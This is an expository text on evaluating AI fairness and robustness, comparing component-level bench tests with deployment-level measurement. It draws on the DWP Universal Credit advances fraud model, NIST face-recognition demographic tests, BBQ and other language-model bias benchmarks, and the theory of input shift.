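# Component-level and deployment-level evaluation of AI fairness and robustness

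## What is tested, where it is tested, and who is affected

Organisations that build, buy or regulate an AI system have two ways to find out how safe and fair it is. Component-level evaluation tests a part of the system, such as a dataset or a trained model, in isolation on inputs that the tester chooses. Deployment-level evaluation measures the whole system in real use, including the people and procedures around it. Each method reveals facts that the other misses. Researchers in different fields use different words for both, so this section first defines the terms using one working system as an example.

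Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for a repayable advance. In the financial year 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. Since 2021 it has used a machine-learning tool to flag requests that look fraudulent before paying them. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) found that the tool was still in use in April 2026.

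DWP describes most of the tool's parts in a public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The training data are past requests for advances and their outcomes. The model is a classifier that uses the details of a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the tool flags requests that score above a threshold. A flagged request goes to a caseworker, and the information on the caseworker's screen is also part of the system. The screen shows no risk score and no sign that a model sent the case, and DWP mixes in a control group of other requests so that caseworkers do not come to expect fraud. The caseworker looks at all the available information and approves or declines the request. A claimant who is refused can appeal or ask again.

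The tool therefore triggers a review by staff. In October 2026 a minister said that the department does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A second tool may follow. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions.

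### Part or whole, bench or real use

Anyone testing an AI system has to decide what to test and where to test it. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two choices, which people often conflate. The paper discusses evaluations that report performance separately for different groups of people.

A speech recogniser, for example, contains an acoustic model for sounds and a language model for word order. Testing the whole recogniser makes it easier to see which groups it will serve badly, while testing the acoustic model alone helps to find out why.

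Their example of the choice of where to test is a face-verification system on an office door. A tester can feed it stored photographs or ask employees and strangers to try to get in. The photographs may not match the lighting at the door or the way people hold their heads. If a guard makes the final decision, testing with photographs also leaves out everything the guard does. Testing at the real door includes all of these factors, but it costs more, and an outside researcher may not be able to arrange it.

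Crossing the two choices gives four cases:

| | On a bench, with inputs the tester chose | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| **A part** | Run a face-matching model on a fixed set of stored photographs (component-level evaluation) | Count how often the advances model flags live requests from each age group |
| **The whole** | Run a complete customer-service chatbot, with its filters and tools, in a sealed copy of its working environment | Follow live advance requests from score to caseworker, payment and appeal, and count the honest claimants who lost money or time (deployment-level evaluation) |

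Component-level evaluation tests part of a system outside live use, and deployment-level evaluation tests the whole system in live use. Much actual practice instead tests a whole system outside live use or a component within it. For applications built on language models, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends testing a sealed copy of the system. Evaluators access the copy as a customer would, with its memory, tools and safeguards reproduced, but cut it off from live services. Such a test can catch a chatbot that invents a refund policy because of a fault in how it looks up documents, which a test of the language model alone would miss. But someone still has to write the questions, and no customer acts on the answers. Counting the flags raised on live claims uses real inputs, but doesn't measure what then happens to the claimants.

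Both component-level and deployment-level evaluations can take place before or after a system's full launch. Gender Shades (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial face-recognition algorithms on stored images. Both were bench tests of products already on sale. Barocas and colleagues note that many of the best-known evaluations have this form, largely because they were carried out by outsiders, who had no access to the systems before release. A deployer can also take deployment-level measurements before a full launch by running a small pilot with real staff and real applicants.

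The advances tool shows that component-level and deployment-level evaluations can give very different results, even for one system in one period of service. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of European citizens in the UK, investigated complaints that the tool discriminated by nationality. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it visited the department, saw classified material and closed the case with an assurance that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. That assurance concerns one component, the model. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) uses the department's statistics on live requests, and shows that in 2024–25 the model was 2.27 times as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national.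 Both findings can be true, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still respond to features of a claim that correlate with it. The ratio does not by itself refute the IMA's conclusion, since the IMA read the fairness assessment before closing the case and its remit covers only some of the non-UK nationals in that figure. But a list of the model's inputs could not have revealed the ratio, which had to be calculated from data on live requests.

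### Where the distinction came from

Much of the present debate goes back to Whittlestone and Clark (2021). *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* argued that states were governing AI with too little information and should build their own capacity to collect it. Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time. They wanted governments to monitor deployed systems for bias and lack of robustness, and offered Gender Shades and the NIST tests as examples of testing that could be made continuous. A footnote makes clear that they had in mind testing commercially available systems on ready-made datasets, so a government could follow the proposal fully without studying the systems where they are used. They acknowledged that datasets and measures would not be enough to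 assess effects on society, and that someone would also have to study how systems interact with social forces.

Testing a model alone misses effects of the system built around it. Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* describes a tool that predicts whether patients in an online therapy programme will improve. The model was right 87% of the time, but its designers could still change how the system behaved without retraining the model, by adjusting the balance between false positives and false negatives or by showing the prediction on a different screen. Coaches who saw the predictions for all their patients in one list found it demotivating, so the designers moved each prediction to the patient's own profile. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) sets out a taxonomy that separates component-level from system-level evaluation. Components include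 data, models, safety guardrails and ordinary software such as user interfaces. System-level evaluation covers the behaviour of the assembled product, including the effects of access to tools and contact with users. The paper gives the example of a car that has a good object-recognition model for parking but is not necessarily safe, because it must also steer and avoid obstacles.

This taxonomy sorts evaluations mainly by what they test. "System-level" and "deployment-level" are not synonyms, because a system-level test may take place outside deployment. Practice has lagged behind the terminology, and in July 2026 Singapore AISI found that a large share of evaluation research still concentrated on models. It recommended component tests to trace the cause of a failure, and monitoring after release because a system's behaviour may shift.

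### Active and passive users

An active user operates a system, gives it input and acts on its output. A passive user is someone whom the system scores, sorts or otherwise affects but who does not operate it. Examples include the claimant who asks for an advance, the welfare applicants whom a model in Amsterdam scored, and people whose faces police software compares with a watchlist. The provider is the organisation that builds and supplies the AI, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. DWP names no outside supplier for the advances tool and is both provider and deployer.

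These terms are not standard. Researchers in value sensitive design, a school of technology design, call people who interact with a system "direct stakeholders" and people who are affected by it but don't interact with it "indirect stakeholders". The European Union's AI Act uses the term "affected persons", while Xia and Zhu use "AI user" and "affected entity". Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes trained "users" from "affected individuals". Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that "decision subjects" should know when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them.

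None of these terms matches "passive user" exactly. An affected entity can be a company or a community, and an active user can also be an affected person. "Stakeholder" is broader still. *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism*, a text on recommender systems, cites a definition from management theory that includes anyone who can affect a firm's objectives or is affected by them.

In the therapy programme that Microsoft Research describes, patients fill in questionnaires about their symptoms, the model turns the scores into a prediction, and a coach reads it and decides how much support to give. The coach is the active user because the coach sees the output and can doubt it, ignore it or act on it. The patient is a passive user, despite having supplied every input. A patient whose doctor consults an AI about a diagnosis is also a passive user, but if the patient goes home and asks a chatbot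 about the symptoms, the patient becomes an active user of that chatbot.

A job applicant who fills in a form that an AI screens is also passive, despite supplying the input, because the employer receives the output and acts on it. In *Fairness*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that such a tool might systematically disadvantage people from certain backgrounds if its training data reflect past discrimination in hiring. The applicant would have little chance of noticing this.

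The DWP caseworker is harder to classify. The caseworker acts on the tool's output, which is the referral, but enters nothing and does not know that a model was involved. "Active user" is still the better label, because the caseworker's decision completes what the model began. The department deliberately limited this use by keeping the score off the screen, so that caseworkers could not defer to it. Microsoft's designers also worried about deference, but they showed the coach the prediction among other facts about the patient.

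Fairness means something different to each group. Active users mostly care whether the tool works as well for them as for others. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of a chatbot for social security information, which is unfair to people who have difficulty accessing the technology it runs on. Passive users care about how often the system is wrong about people like them and how much those errors harm them. They also have less say in the test. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) observe in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* that AI experts or regulators typically carry out such assessments.

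### Risk, robustness and input shift

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Xia and Zhu define risk assessment similarly and reserve "impact assessment" for wider and longer-term effects. In the advances tool, the model and threshold largely determine how often honest claimants are flagged, and the rest of the process determines how much a flag harms them. DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model flagged and a caseworker then approved, while requests unaffected by fraud controls were paid the same day. The same model would pose a larger risk if caseworkers were slower. The median also does not show the longest waits, which matter most to someone who asked for an advance to buy food.

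Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change. Whittlestone and Clark suggest measuring it by comparing a system's accuracy across environments. The most common reason to worry about robustness is input shift, a difference between the inputs in the test and those the system meets in use. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop that counts its customers with a camera high on the wall. If a tester checks the software on well-lit photographs taken from the front, the results will probably not hold in the shop. There are several kinds of input shift, and they differ in how they limit what can be concluded from a test.

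Poor lighting can also create a fairness problem. Barocas and colleagues noted that it harmed face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss a gap between groups that appears in a dim corridor.

### Counting errors by group

A system can have high overall accuracy and still fail completely for one group. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, 90 of 100 test cases come from one group and 10 from another, so a system that gets every case right for the first group and every case wrong for the second scores 90%. Fairness measures therefore start from counts for each group.

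The tester compares every output with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for that case. A person whom the system rightly flags is a true positive (TP) and one whom it wrongly flags a false positive (FP). A person whom it wrongly passes over is a false negative (FN) and one whom it rightly passes over a true negative (TN). With *N* for everyone in the group, the measures are:

- base rate = (TP + FN) / *N*, the share for whom the thing being predicted is true
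- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share flagged among people who should be
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share flagged among people who should not be
- false positive share = FP / *N*, the share of the whole group that the system wrongly flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right

Here they are for two invented groups of benefit applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
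|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent, flagged (TP) | 160 | 40 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged (FN) | 40 | 10 |
| Honest, flagged (FP) | 80 | 95 |
| Honest, not flagged (TN) | 720 | 855 |
| Base rate | 20% | 5% |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 80/800 = 10% | 95/950 = 10% |
| False positive share | 80/1,000 = 8% | 95/1,000 = 9.5% |
| Precision | 160/240 = 67% | 40/135 = 30% |

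The tool catches the same fraction of fraud in both groups and troubles the same fraction of honest people, which sounds even-handed. Yet a flag on somebody in group A is right two times in three, and a flag on somebody in group B is wrong more than two times in three. The base rate makes the difference. Writing *b* for it, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

false positive share = FPR × (1 − *b*)

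precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

When the share of actual positives, *b*, falls, precision drops even if the model's true positive and false positive rates stay the same. This matters in component-level tests, where the tester chooses *b*. The same fraud detection tool would have a precision of 89% on a test set that is half fraud, but 14% among real applicants if one in fifty is a fraudster.

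Lowering the threshold also changes the counts, because the system then catches more fraud but flags more honest people. Who is harmed by an error depends on what the system predicts. In the therapy programme, a positive is a patient who is predicted to improve, so a false positive is someone who needed extra help and may not get it. Demirchyan notes in *Algorithmic fairness* that a law requiring fairness tests has to state which definition of fairness it means, and that choosing one is not simple.

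DWP's figures show how much that choice matters. Its assessment compares groups on the share of requests that the model flags and on precision, the share of flagged requests that caseworkers declined. Requests from claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged as those from claimants aged 35 to 44, but flagged requests from the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be declined. The department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and committed to retraining it. These figures cover only 2024–25; the department sent MPs a newer assessment in July 2026 with the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

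The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals, and its flags were correct about equally often in both groups (a ratio of 0.97, not statistically different from 1). If the same fraction of flags is wrong in both groups, non-UK nationals also have about 2.27 times the false positive share, meaning wrong flags per request. If fraud is also rare in both groups, their false positive rate must be roughly double, though the published tables do not give that rate. The higher flag rate may reflect where fraud occurs, but equal precision still leaves honest non-UK claimants with reason to complain.

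Even these numbers depend on the caseworkers. When a caseworker wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the refusal counts as a correct flag and raises the model's measured precision. The department could examine only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. The assessment therefore has no figures for race, sex or disability.

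## Tests of datasets and models on their own

Someone testing a component on its own can avoid the gaps in DWP's fairness figures by choosing the people in the test and asking each of them about race, sex and disability. The result then depends on how well the tester chose those people, so component-level evaluation begins with the data.

### Auditing a dataset

An auditor starts by counting who is in the dataset. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews et al., 2025) cites estimates that about 89% of the images in COCO, a collection of photographs for computer vision, come from high-income countries and 3% from Africa. The paper introduces FHIBE, an image set that Sony AI built for fairness tests, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 11.5% from high-income countries. Neither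 dataset resembles the world's population. FHIBE does not need to, because a fairness test requires enough people from every group, but a model's average accuracy on FHIBE would not describe its accuracy on any real population.

Counting images by one attribute at a time also hides combinations of attributes that have few images. Dividing FHIBE by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. If a model fails on one image out of nine, its measured error rate is 11%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 48%.

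The auditor then asks how people made the labels, including those for each person's group. Most of the 27 earlier datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE consist of pictures scraped from the internet, and the people in them never stated their age or ancestry. Researchers who reuse such pictures often guess, and when they guess wrong, they count a model's error toward the wrong group. For FHIBE, the subjects described themselves. The team asked for pronouns, which people disclose more readily than gender identity, and for ancestry, because racial categories differ between countries.

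An auditor can compare how often each ground-truth label occurs in each group. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues list several measures of this kind in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to measure whether AI meets ethical principles. Suppose that past caseworkers marked 8% of one group's benefit claims as fraudulent and 3% of another's. The audit would reveal the gap, but not whether the first group committed more fraud or the caseworkers judged its claims more harshly.

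Documentation lets an outsider check all this. FHIBE's records include the camera, lighting and scene for each picture, and an anonymous identifier for whoever made or checked each label. They also cover consent, which only four of the datasets in the comparison mention. Seven well-known datasets had been withdrawn by their creators, usually without a stated reason. People pictured in FHIBE can withdraw their consent, and the team has promised to replace their images, so a later tester may not be using the same set.

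This care cost the team about $74 for each published image, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, of which it kept about a third, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform.

The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that many widely used text benchmarks represent groups unevenly, contain traces of how annotators worked, or let stereotypes into the test items. A dataset without these faults does not guarantee a fair model, since a model trained on balanced data can still make more errors for one group than for another.

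### From inputs to a comparison

To test a model, the tester chooses the groups, prepares inputs for each, scores the outputs and compares the scores. The inputs can be samples of real cases or matched pairs.

*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tests a model on a sample of short biographies of real people. The model scores how likely each person is to have a certain occupation. The auditors know the true occupations, so they can calculate the AUC for men and women separately. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks someone who has the job above someone who does not. It differed between the sexes by roughly 0.02 to 0.045 on average. Using real biographies makes the test realistic, but men and women may write about themselves differently, so the gap may not come from gender itself.

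Matched pairs remove that doubt by changing only the attribute of interest. Researchers at Malt, a French company that matches freelancers with clients, used this approach in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026). They based artificial candidate profiles on 660,000 real ones and gave each artificial profile "twins" who differ only in demographic details. If a search model ranks twins differently, the demographic detail is the only possible cause. The team found gaps between twins in grammatically gendered languages, where the word for an occupation can change with the person's sex. The drawback of this test is that all the candidates are artificial.

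The last step is to decide which differences are more than chance, and this gets harder as the number of groups grows. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, so at the usual 5% significance level a tester would expect nine or ten "significant" gaps even if the model had no real differences between groups. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people and divided the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 190 pairs, a gap would then count only if its *p*-value fell below about 0.00026. This guards against false alarms but misses some real gaps in small groups.

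Their results show why the groups have to be specific. Across eight vision tasks, models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But individual models broke the pattern. Of two face detectors, RetinaFace did worst on a group of men with African ancestry, while MTCNN did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of men with European ancestry. (The groups go by pronoun, so "men" here means people who use "he".)

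### A benchmark for faces

NIST's test of face verification, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, is the longest-running public example of such a comparison. In 2019 NIST measured how accuracy varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. It found more false matches among women, East Asian and African people, the old, and the very young, though the size of the gaps differed greatly between algorithms. NIST has kept testing since.

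One item in the current test might be a pair of portraits of two different women, both over 65 and both born in Nigeria. The algorithm returns a similarity score, and if the score reaches the threshold, the result is a false match. The false match rate, which is the false positive rate of a comparison, is the share of such different-person pairs that reach the threshold. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, each pair shares a sex, an age group and a region of birth, which makes the two people harder to tell apart than a random pair. The threshold is the same for everyone and gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. NIST reports the lowest and highest rates across five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between them.

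In June 2026 NIST's Patrick Grother presented detailed results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics had submitted in 2023. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, picked out these groups:

| Both people in the pair are | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Poland | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Women aged 20 or under, born in Kenya | about 1 in 200 |
| Women over 65, born in Nigeria | about 1 in 72 |

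The last rate is more than 200 times the first. These figures come from one older algorithm, so they do not describe the whole market. But Grother adds that false match rates still vary with demographics for most algorithms in the continuing tests.

The test also separates two errors with different causes. When an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, the cause is often a bad photograph. A camera set for people of average height captures a very tall person at an angle, and poor lighting loses detail in dark skin. False matches between different people occur even with excellent portraits. NIST suggests that they can arise when the training data include few people from a group. That explanation would fit Grother's observation that some Chinese algorithms produce few false matches on Chinese faces. A deployer can therefore reduce missed matches with better cameras and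 lighting, but needs the provider's help to reduce false matches.

Searching a database for a face is harder than comparing two photographs, because the algorithm must not match the photograph to any stranger in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test on a database of about 350,000 people. For one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who were not in the database produced a false match about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. For a second algorithm, the largest highlighted gap was a factor of 19, between West African and East European women. For a third, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women.

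These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. An East Asian woman therefore had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. If nearly all false matches occur within a group and increase in proportion to its size, the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of about 60 in the ratio of 200. NIST warns that the table does not apply to other databases. A buyer can use it to compare products but not to predict how many false matches to expect.

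### A benchmark for language models

The most familiar fairness test for language models is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Google used it on PaLM 2, and Anthropic used it on early versions of Claude. Here is an invented question in the same form: "A boy and a girl have just sat a maths test. Who is bad at maths?" The options are the boy, the girl and "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text contains no evidence about either child's ability. A second version adds that the boy failed, which makes "the boy" correct.

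*MASCRDM* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Let *r* be the share of stereotyped answers among all answers that name a group. Then:

bias score, clear questions = 100 × (2*r* − 1)

bias score, ambiguous questions = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2*r* − 1)

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 180 of 200 ambiguous questions and names a person in the other 20, following the stereotype in 15 of them. Then *r* is 0.75, accuracy is 0.9 and the bias score is 5. A score of zero means the errors follow the stereotype as often as they go against it. A model that never answered "unknown" and split its guesses evenly would also score zero while getting every ambiguous question wrong, so the bias score is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

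*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether a model distinguishes between describing discrimination and practising it, which BBQ cannot show. The benchmark has 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group. The model must say who is likely to be picked and who should be picked.

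In one item, two people who differ only in race compete for a single interview for a field service technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the privileged candidate would be picked, citing documented discrimination, but chose the marginalised candidate when asked who should be picked. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal on both questions.

A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, marks each answer +1 if it favours the privileged candidate, −1 if it favours the marginalised one and 0 if it treats them alike. Each tested model answers three times, and the majority mark counts. The main score measures the gap between how often a model treats the candidates equally when deciding and when predicting, and is positive if it does so more often when deciding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 +0.52, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the test does not rank one above the other.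 GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 on scenarios that required it to pick one candidate and +0.02 on the rest.

A model can score low here without discriminating. GPT-5.5 scored low because it often gave equal verdicts even when asked what would probably happen. The score also assumes that equal candidates deserve equal verdicts when the model makes the decision, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that defenders of affirmative action would dispute this.

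A Claude model marked other Claude models and may have favored them. The team checked 720 verdicts against a human, who agreed on 98.8%, and another 720 against an OpenAI model, which agreed on 99.2%, so the marking looks sound. But a Claude model also wrote the scenarios, and checks on the marking cannot show whether that helped the other Claude models.

The order of the candidates was a more instructive problem. The main runs always listed the privileged candidate first. When the researchers reversed the order, they found that all six models tended to choose the first candidate listed when they had to pick between equals. Averaged over both orders, the models' choices leaned towards the marginalised candidate. A tester who used only the original order could have reported a bias towards the privileged candidate instead.

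### How stable the scores are

Small choices of presentation affect BBQ scores too. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave BBQ's questions to 13 models in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed in how the answer options looked (letters, numbers, bullets and so on) and in whether the model stated its answer before or after its reasons. These differences have nothing to do with fairness, but in the median case the format explained 55% of the variation in a model's bias score on clear questions and 61% on ambiguous ones.

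Those percentages can make the effect of format seem larger than it is. Each describes one model on one category of question, where the only other source of variation was chance between runs. With 22 formats and five runs each, format would appear to explain about 19% of the variation even if it had no effect. The percentages therefore show that format usually matters more than chance, but not that it matters more than the differences between models. The rankings are stronger evidence on that point. In the categories that Tang and colleagues plotted, models often moved through the whole range of ranks as the format changed.

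The GLM 4.7 Flash model's score for bias about physical appearance ranged from −0.002 to +0.122, on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the format. The reported 57-fold difference, with a change of sign, is so large because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. A tester might have reported no bias with one format and modest bias with another.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some studies calculate BBQ scores with the original formula while others use their own, and that few check whether a model gives the same answers when asked again under normal settings. Two published BBQ scores may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model. Scores on the newer benchmark also vary with the wording of the prompt. When Bhargava and colleagues removed single words from a simplified prompt, no model's average score changed sign, but some moved by as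 much as 0.46, enough to reorder the models.

A tester can reduce these problems by running a test in many formats and reporting the spread of results. Tang and colleagues instead had two copies of a model discuss a BBQ question, and gave one copy an identity, such as a Black physician. They counted how often each copy adopted the other's answer after a disagreement, and checked whether the rate changed with the identity. Across 8 million conversations, each model showed typical patterns that held across different sets of questions. This may be a steadier measure, but it still tests models without any people taking part.

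### Whether bench scores predict behaviour in realistic tasks

A stable score could still fail to predict unfairness in use. In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. They compared the results of a standard test for stereotyped associations in the embeddings with bias in two applications built on them, one that worked out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detected hate speech. They concluded that bias in the embeddings did not correlate with bias in the applications.

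Lum, Anthis and colleagues asked the same question about chat models in *Bias in Language Models* (2024). They gave conventional tests of gender bias to seven versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, both now old. In one test, the model decided whether "he" or "she" in a sentence meant the physician or the secretary. In another, the researchers compared how probable the model found male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". The same models then did three tasks that people actually give chatbots: writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain occupation, describing a typical user of a product, and writing a short exercise for learners of English.

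The team applied the same three measures to both kinds of task, across 40 occupations:

- stereotype: how much more often the output follows the usual gender for an occupation than goes against it
- neutrality: how far each occupation is from an even split between men and women, averaged
- skew: how far the output leans towards men overall

Skew and distance from neutrality measure different things. A model that makes 90% of its nurses women and 90% of its engineers men has no skew, but it is 0.8 away from neutrality on a scale from 0 to 1.

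In the conventional tests, the middle-sized Llama 2 model scored as the least biased of the three sizes on all three measures. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased for neutrality only in the English exercises, for skew only in the bedtime stories, and for stereotype in none. The conventional tests therefore identified the least biased model in two cases out of nine, while picking at random would identify it in three on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results from the realistic tasks also agreed little with each other, which suggests that a model has no single level of gender bias.

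This study is small and covers one kind of bias, and nine comparisons among three models cannot prove that the correlation is zero. Its "realistic" tasks were also bench tests, with prompts that the researchers wrote. But the mismatch does not seem confined to old models or to gender. In 2026, Jouanneau and colleagues found that models' scores on MTEB, a general benchmark for the kind of model that search tools use, diverged from their performance on hiring tasks.

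Rismani and colleagues reviewed the wider literature, collecting 791 measures from 257 papers. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Of the measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 16.2% the data and 25.4% the interaction between users and output, with some measures counted in more than one category. Among fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or the output. The main search ended in August 2023 and covered two computing databases, so it missed the newest benchmarks and probably many studies of deployed systems in other fields.

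Only 26.9% of the measures came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result. Practitioners often use rules of thumb instead, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's.

A test score probably predicts a system's behaviour in use better when the test closely resembles the task. NIST's test compares two portraits against a threshold, as a face-verification gate does, so it differs from use mainly in the people, the photographs and the staff. BBQ's questions have no such counterpart in use, since, as Lum and colleagues point out, hardly anyone would ask a chatbot to guess whether an unnamed boy or girl is better at maths.

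### What bench tests do well

A bench test can be repeated exactly, so it is the best way to compare products. NIST runs each new algorithm on the same photographs, which it keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. Repeating a test also shows whether algorithms have improved. Grother ran four algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, and the two from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match.

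Control over the inputs also helps to trace a fault to its cause. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he", and they used detailed labels to link the gap to hairstyles, which varied more among the women. A developer who knows this can make the model cope better with changes of hair, whereas knowing only about the gap might have led them to collect more photographs of women.

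The same labels resolved a contradiction between two datasets. Software that detects people in pictures was more accurate for darker skin when tested on FHIBE, but more accurate for lighter skin when tested on an older dataset called FACET. For one detector, the team found that accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. Among pictures showing most of the body, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant. Live monitoring would rarely record enough about each picture for such an analysis.

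Finally, a tester can find a fault before it harms anyone. Xiang and colleagues showed FHIBE's portraits to BLIP-2, an older model that answers questions about images, and asked what crime each person had committed. The only proper answer was that the portrait gave no evidence of a crime. BLIP-2 produced abusive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. The subjects had agreed to let researchers use their pictures to look for bias, and nobody acted on the answers.

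## What theory says about carrying a test result into use

Anyone who uses a test result to predict how a system will perform in deployment assumes that something stays the same between the two settings. Which results carry over depends on what stays the same.

Let *X* stand for an input, such as the details on a claim form, *Y* for the correct answer and *A* for the person's group. *P*(*X*) describes the mix of inputs, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) gives the chance of each correct answer for a particular input. Input shift has three basic kinds:

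- The mix of inputs changes (researchers call this covariate shift). *P*(*X*) is different in use, but *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same. A camera moves from a bright office to a dim corridor, while each face still belongs to the same person.
- The base rate changes (label shift). *P*(*Y*) is different, but *P*(*X* | *Y*) stays the same. Fraud becomes rarer, while fraudulent claims and honest claims each look as they did before.
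- The relation between input and correct answer changes. *P*(*Y* | *X*) is different even if the mix of inputs is not. A government relaxes a rule, and a claim that would have been fraudulent last year is now honest.

A new base rate also changes *P*(*Y* | *X*), since a suspicious form is less likely to be fraudulent when fraud is rare. But the new base rate determines the size of that change, whereas a change of rules can change the correct answers by any amount.

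| What changes | What stays the same | Bench results that carry over | Bench results that may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | The chance of each correct answer for a given input | Accuracy on each kind of input | Overall accuracy, true and false positive rates, precision, share flagged |
| The base rate in each group | How inputs look within a group, given the correct answer | True and false positive rates in each group | Overall accuracy, precision, share flagged |
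| The relation between input and correct answer | The mix of inputs | Share flagged | Every measure that uses the correct answer |

A model computes its output from the input alone. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not, the model flags the same people as before, so no one can detect the change just by counting flags.

According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the usual problem in computer vision is a change in the mix of inputs, because people label a picture the same way wherever it comes from. In tables of records, the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes, because the tables leave out things that matter. For instance, two workers of the same age, schooling and occupation may earn different wages in two states for reasons the table doesn't record. Models for credit, welfare and fraud mostly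 work from such tables, so their test results are probably harder to carry over than those of a face-matching model.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a fraud detection tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for two groups of claimants. The tester used a test set in which half of each group's claims were fraudulent. In use, the base rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B:

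| | Test set, either group | Group A in use | Group B in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Share flagged | 45% | 17% | 31% |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| False positive share | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 89% | 87% |

In testing, the tool looked fair by every measure in the table. In use, it flags group B almost twice as often as group A, and more than half of its flags in group A are wrong. Its error rates are unchanged and still equal across the two groups. Overall accuracy has risen because the tool classifies honest claims more accurately than fraudulent ones, and honest claims now make up a larger share of the total.

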